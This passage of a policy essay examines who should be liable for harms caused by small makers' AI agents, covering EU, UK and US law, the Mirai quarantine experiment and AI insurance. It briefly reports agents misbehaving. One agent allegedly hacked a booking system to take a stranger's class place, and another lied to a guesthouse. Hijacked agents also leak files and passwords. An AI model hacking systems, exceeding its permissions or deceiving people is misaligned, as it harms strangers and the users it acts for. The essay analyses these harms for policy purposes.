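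The directive covers private data but not business records, so she would have to prove fault under national law to claim for the bookings. The EU considered making such claims easier. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) describes a proposal under which courts would have presumed that a proven fault had caused the harm. The Commission later withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal.

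The directive doesn't cover some harm to strangers. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and took another person's place. Missing a class is neither an injury nor damage to property or data, so the person who lost the place would get no compensation under the directive.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with what the company should have done before the attack. Most of its duties start in December 2027, and what they cover depends on how the agent gets to its users.

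| How users get the agent | Who has duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Paid download | The maker, in full |
| App that depends on the maker's servers | The maker, for both the app and the servers |
| Website only | Generally nobody |
| Free open-source code with no business behind it | Nobody, or lighter duties for an organisation that supports the project |
| Paid product built on open-source code | The seller, in full |

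The Cyber Resilience Act leaves a significant gap for agents offered only through a website. Separate EU security rules cover cloud services, but mostly those of medium-sized and larger companies, so the four-person company could avoid both laws by dropping its app. Its customers might not be worse off, since a maker can repair a hosted agent faster than a downloaded one, but no regulator could use these laws to make the company repair it. Where the Cyber Resilience Act does apply, it also helps victims, because under the Product Liability Directive a court will presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

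According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, the Act has no separate category for agents, but its existing definitions cover them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and that agents don't necessarily qualify. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

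An AI agent that books travel is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a general assistant could be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a product marketed for almost any use as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) adds that several agents contributing to one decision would count as a single system. The draft isn't binding, but it would give small makers a good reason to sell agents with one narrow purpose, which would also need fewer permissions.

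Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office supervises most agents whose maker also made the model, such as ChatGPT Agent. National authorities supervise agents built on someone else's model, unless they are part of a very large online platform. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to supply the expertise needed to oversee agents, and under this arrangement many national authorities each need it. But the Omnibus also allows fines for suppliers that withhold information the maker of a high-risk system needs, which should help small makers deal with large model providers.

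The four-person company faces small fines under the AI Act. The maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for smaller companies. With yearly revenue of $2.4 million, the company could owe at most $72,000 for such a breach, about a fifth of its yearly earnings if it keeps $3 per subscriber each month.

One new EU prohibition comes close to a baseline requirement. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that foreseeably produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against doing so. The rule covers companies of every size, and the safeguards must account for users who try to get around them. Makers of cheap agents already have a duty to protect strangers from this kind of harm, but there is no equivalent rule for malicious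 emails or invented bereavements.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's device security law covers physical products, so it doesn't apply to an agent that users download separately. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, and it is unsettled whether downloaded software counts as goods. A guesthouse owner in Manchester would probably have to prove negligence, and British courts seldom let strangers recover purely financial losses. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, took on a review of product liability in 2025.

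An owner in Chicago could sue for negligence or under product liability law. Herbosch explains that American courts would usually treat a harmful AI output as a design defect, which makes the developer liable only if it could reasonably have made the product safer. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that if courts consider AI socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

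To judge carelessness, a court can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. Suppose it would have cost the company $5,000 to make the agent ask before sending an attachment to a new recipient. Without that safeguard, its 10,000 subscribers' agents cause two incidents like the owner's each year, costing $19,200 in total. The company was therefore careless to leave it out. Victims can prove carelessness most easily when the missing safeguard is cheap and well understood. If the owner instead argued that the model needed better training, experts would have to dispute what better training could have achieved.

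American AI safety laws mostly cover the largest developers. California's SB 53 makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). It caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

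At $20 a month, the four-person company would need more than two million subscribers to reach New York's threshold, and it doesn't train models anyway. These measures may make the model it rents safer, but they don't affect whether its agent asks before emailing a stranger. State attorneys general can use ordinary consumer protection law against small companies too, though Axios's example involves a large one. More than a dozen of them have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack.

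In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted government agencies and state-owned companies from running OpenClaw on office computers. Such a rule applies to the user, so it works even when there is no company behind the agent to fine. It protects those offices and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it doesn't cover agents that people run at home.

### Where a duty works best

A duty is most useful when it falls on a company that can see the problem, can fix it, and has something to lose if it doesn't. No single company in an agent's supply chain meets all three conditions for every kind of harm.

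| Company | Duty it is best placed to carry out | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent maker | Permissions, approvals, logs, stop control | May be poor or hard to find |
| Model provider | Alignment, spotting misuse, cutting off unsafe makers | Has no control over downloaded models |
| Marketplace or app store | Verifying sellers, removing dangerous agents and add-ons | Users can install from elsewhere |
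| Host | Closing exposed control panels, suspending hijacked agents | Many agents run on home computers |
| Internet provider | Isolating machines that attack others | Can't read encrypted traffic |

The agent maker should be responsible for permissions, because it is the only company that knows what its product is for. The model provider can't tell whether an email to a guesthouse is a normal booking request or something the user never wanted. But if the agent lies to the guesthouse, the cause is mainly the model's training, which a four-person company can't redo. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies should share it when their choices in hosting or deploying a model contribute to the harm. That seems right for misaligned conduct such as lying, but less so for careless permissions.

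Model providers can stop serving a maker, as OpenAI did after the scandal over a talking teddy bear. If providers were partly liable for their customers' agents, they would have good reason to ask customers beforehand what they were building, and to test widely used products.

Marketplaces can help most when sellers would otherwise be anonymous. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim can claim compensation from an online marketplace that made a product look like its own and doesn't promptly name a responsible company. An app store that lists other companies' agents could avoid this liability by making the seller's identity clear, which would at least tell the victim whom to sue. A marketplace for add-ons can also warn everyone who installed a malicious one, which would be much harder for the police or a regulator.

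The best evidence on duties for companies that neither made nor sold a product comes from the Mirai botnet. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 87% of infected addresses were on home broadband networks. Internet providers could therefore identify the owners, which outsiders usually couldn't do.

The researchers ran a randomised experiment with a European internet provider that had several million customers. From November 2017 to April 2018, they randomly assigned newly detected Mirai cases to one of three groups, which were quarantined, sent an email or told nothing for 14 days. Quarantine blocked everything except 41 permitted domains, including webmail and online banking, and showed customers how to remove the infection. Customers could usually end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done.

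| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The email had no measurable effect. Quarantine raised the clean-up rate by 18 percentage points compared with doing nothing, but the groups were so small that the true gain could be from about 3 to 33 points. Most infections would have ended anyway, probably because restarting a device removes Mirai.

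The clean-up also seemed to last. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five were infected again during five months of monitoring. In the laboratory, Mirai reinfected vulnerable devices within minutes, and Çetin and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain the difference. Customers didn't need to understand the problem to fix it. About a third ran a virus scanner on their computer, which can't clean a camera, but many also unplugged the infected device.

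About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, or roughly three for each additional customer whose device was clean after two weeks. Four of the 40 said they couldn't work. The provider paid for the quarantine and the support, but the benefit went mostly to the botnet's targets. It didn't quarantine customers of its cheaper brand. Çetin and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may have to make internet providers legally responsible for acting on infected devices.

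The method was also practical on a larger scale. In an earlier study, Çetin, Altena and colleagues analysed 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers over seven months in 2017. The provider in that study was KPN, a Dutch company, according to slides by Noroozian.

The host or the model provider is often best placed to quarantine an agent. An internet provider can see that a machine is flooding a website, but it may miss a hijacked agent that sends a thief one file, because that produces very little traffic. A cloud host can scan its own network for open OpenClaw control panels. The experiment suggests that emailing the owners would achieve little, but the host could block outside access to each panel until the owner logs in and sets a password, while letting the agent keep working.

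Clean-up would also achieve less for agents than for cameras. Once a camera stops sending traffic, the harm stops, but a thief can keep using passwords copied from an agent even after the agent is cleaned up. The notice would therefore have to tell owners to change their passwords and cancel the agent's access to other accounts. If the agent runs at home on a downloaded model, the internet provider is the only company in the table that could isolate it, and only when the agent's behaviour is visible from outside.

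### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, the guesthouse owner wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* sets out the main argument for it, which is that AI decisions are so opaque that victims usually can't prove negligence or a defect. If companies pay for all the harm they cause, they also have reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of.

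Before victims can prove a case, they have to identify the maker and sue. Suppose one victim in five can identify the maker, a quarter of those sue, and half of the lawsuits succeed. Then one victim in 40 would win.

| Rule | Can identify the maker | Then sue | Then win | Harm the maker pays for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20% | 25% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Strict liability | 20% | 25% | 100% | 5% |
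| Negligence, traceable agents | 100% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Strict liability, traceable agents | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

These rates are invented, and strict liability wouldn't let every victim win, but the rates show that making agents traceable could matter more than changing the standard of proof. The camera maker in the earlier example spent nothing on protection until it bore a fifth of the harm, so only the last combination would have made it act. More victims might also sue if they expected to win, which would favour strict liability.

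The judgment-proof problem described earlier favours a negligence rule for companies that lack the money to pay damages. A regulator can make that rule work better by listing the precautions it expects. The four-person company can act more easily on a short list of required permissions and approvals than on the threat of a judgment larger than everything it owns.

Courts already have some ways to handle uncertain proof. Lior notes that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, as when a driverless car runs a red light. Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical cases, in which a patient who lost a chance of recovery receives damages in proportion to that chance. Under that rule, if a missing safeguard would have stopped 60% of attacks like the one on the guesthouse, the owner would receive $5,760 of her $9,600 loss.

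Herbosch also argues that users should be responsible for harm when they understood the risk and took it anyway. That is fair when a doctor relies on a tool with a known error rate. It is harder to apply to someone who turned off an agent's permission requests because there were too many. The guesthouse owner never accepted the risk, so a warning shown to the user is no reason to deny her compensation.

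All this suggests that small makers should be held to a negligence rule with listed precautions, and model providers to stricter liability when the model's own behavior causes the harm. Providers would pass on the cost, but the greater danger is that they would stop serving small makers because they can't easily check for those makers' mistakes. That would push small makers towards open-weight models, where nobody can cut off their access.

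### Insurance

Insurance could help when a maker can't pay, since an insurer would compensate the guesthouse owner even if the company went bankrupt. It could also prevent harm, as many people have hoped, if insurers charged careless companies more. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that this is unlikely to work without liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little reason to insure against it.

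The US government once had similar hopes for cybersecurity, as Schwarcz and Wolff recount in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow, expecting insurers to find out which protections worked and reward companies that used them. The market grew, but it did little to improve security. Companies often didn't report attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

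Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were careful. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether the company used it properly, so most based prices on revenue and industry. Some lawyers insurers hired to oversee investigations didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, because victims might use the record in court.

Insurance with premiums based on revenue can weaken the effect of liability. Suppose an agent maker is liable for all the harm it causes, and an insurer covers 90% of every claim. Better safeguards don't lower the premium, so they save the maker only its own 10% of the claims, which is too little to make the camera maker spend anything on them. Compulsory insurance could therefore guarantee that victims get paid while giving makers less reason to prevent the harm.

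Tech Policy Press is more hopeful. It credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication, which adds a step to a password login, standard in industry. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it but say insurers have struggled to make sure companies use it properly. If insurers can enforce anything, it will probably be simple controls like this. For agents, that could mean a spending limit or a login on the control panel, both of which an insurer could test before selling a policy.

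So far, insurers have been cautious about AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an assessment in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and struggled with five more. The most basic problem was that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some large AI companies that couldn't buy enough cover have considered setting aside investors' money instead, which a four-person company can't do on a useful scale.

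Several start-ups are trying to solve this by helping insurers price AI risks. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI describes a busy market of such companies, though its author works for one of them. Pricing the risk should be easier for a travel-booking agent with fixed permissions than for a general assistant. But many small makers use the same few models, so one new attack could bring an insurer that covers many of them thousands of claims in a day.

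### Objections to regulation

Critics are right that fixed costs hurt small companies most, as they do with security labels. Yearly checks costing $10,000 would take about 3% of the four-person company's earnings, but more than half the earnings of a maker with 500 subscribers. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, argued that the AI Act's high-risk duties were disproportionate for its members. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the Omnibus for addressing several of their concerns. For example, small and medium-sized companies can now meet some of the Act's quality management rules in a simplified way.

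Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a malicious email does the guesthouse owner the same damage whatever the size of the company that made the agent. It would be better to base duties on what the agent can do. A program that only summarises documents needs few checks, while one that sends email and spends money needs more, even if only two people built it. Makers could also share the cost of certification. If 200 of them used the same tested wrapper, and certifying it cost $100,000 a year, each would pay $500. A flaw in that wrapper would affect all 200 products, so the tests would have to be thorough.

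Responsibility is harder to assign for open-source projects, because volunteers who publish code for free can't pay for audits and often don't know who uses it. The Cyber Resilience Act spares them and puts the full duties on whoever sells a product built on their code, which seems fair. But when people download a free agent and run it themselves, nobody has those duties. Marketplaces and hosts can cover part of this gap. Sparing volunteers leaves the rest uncovered, and it could be large if many people use agents like OpenClaw at home.

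Regulation can also protect large companies from competition. A model provider that has to vet its customers might turn away makers whose agents compete with its own and call this a safety decision. Regulators could require providers to publish their criteria, give written reasons for refusals and offer a right of appeal. These rules would reduce the danger but not remove it, because an appeal takes months and a small maker may not survive that long without a model.

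Herbosch is concerned that heavy liability may delay useful products, because early versions of a technology can bring benefits that their makers can't charge for, such as lessons that make later versions safer. He suggests that society could bear part of the risk. If it does, the money should come from public funds, so that the guesthouse owner doesn't have to pay for other people's progress.

The AI Act shows how slowly rules can arrive. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the Commission proposed it in April 2021, before AI agents were in widespread use, and its main high-risk duties now start more than six and a half years later. The Omnibus attributes the latest delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which may not be true of agents.

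A list of forbidden phrases for prompt injection might be outdated in a week, but a time limit for the stop control lasts longer because it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses. Lawmakers can put lasting requirements like the time limit in the law and leave test methods to standards that experts revise every year. Rules about the model's conduct will still lag behind, and Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers in deciding which safeguards to require.

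Schwarcz and Wolff nevertheless argue for early rules on reporting, audits and tests, because waiting also does harm. In 2002 California required companies to disclose breaches of personal data, but no federal law required reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022. For those two decades, insurers and regulators lacked the records they needed to work out which protections helped.
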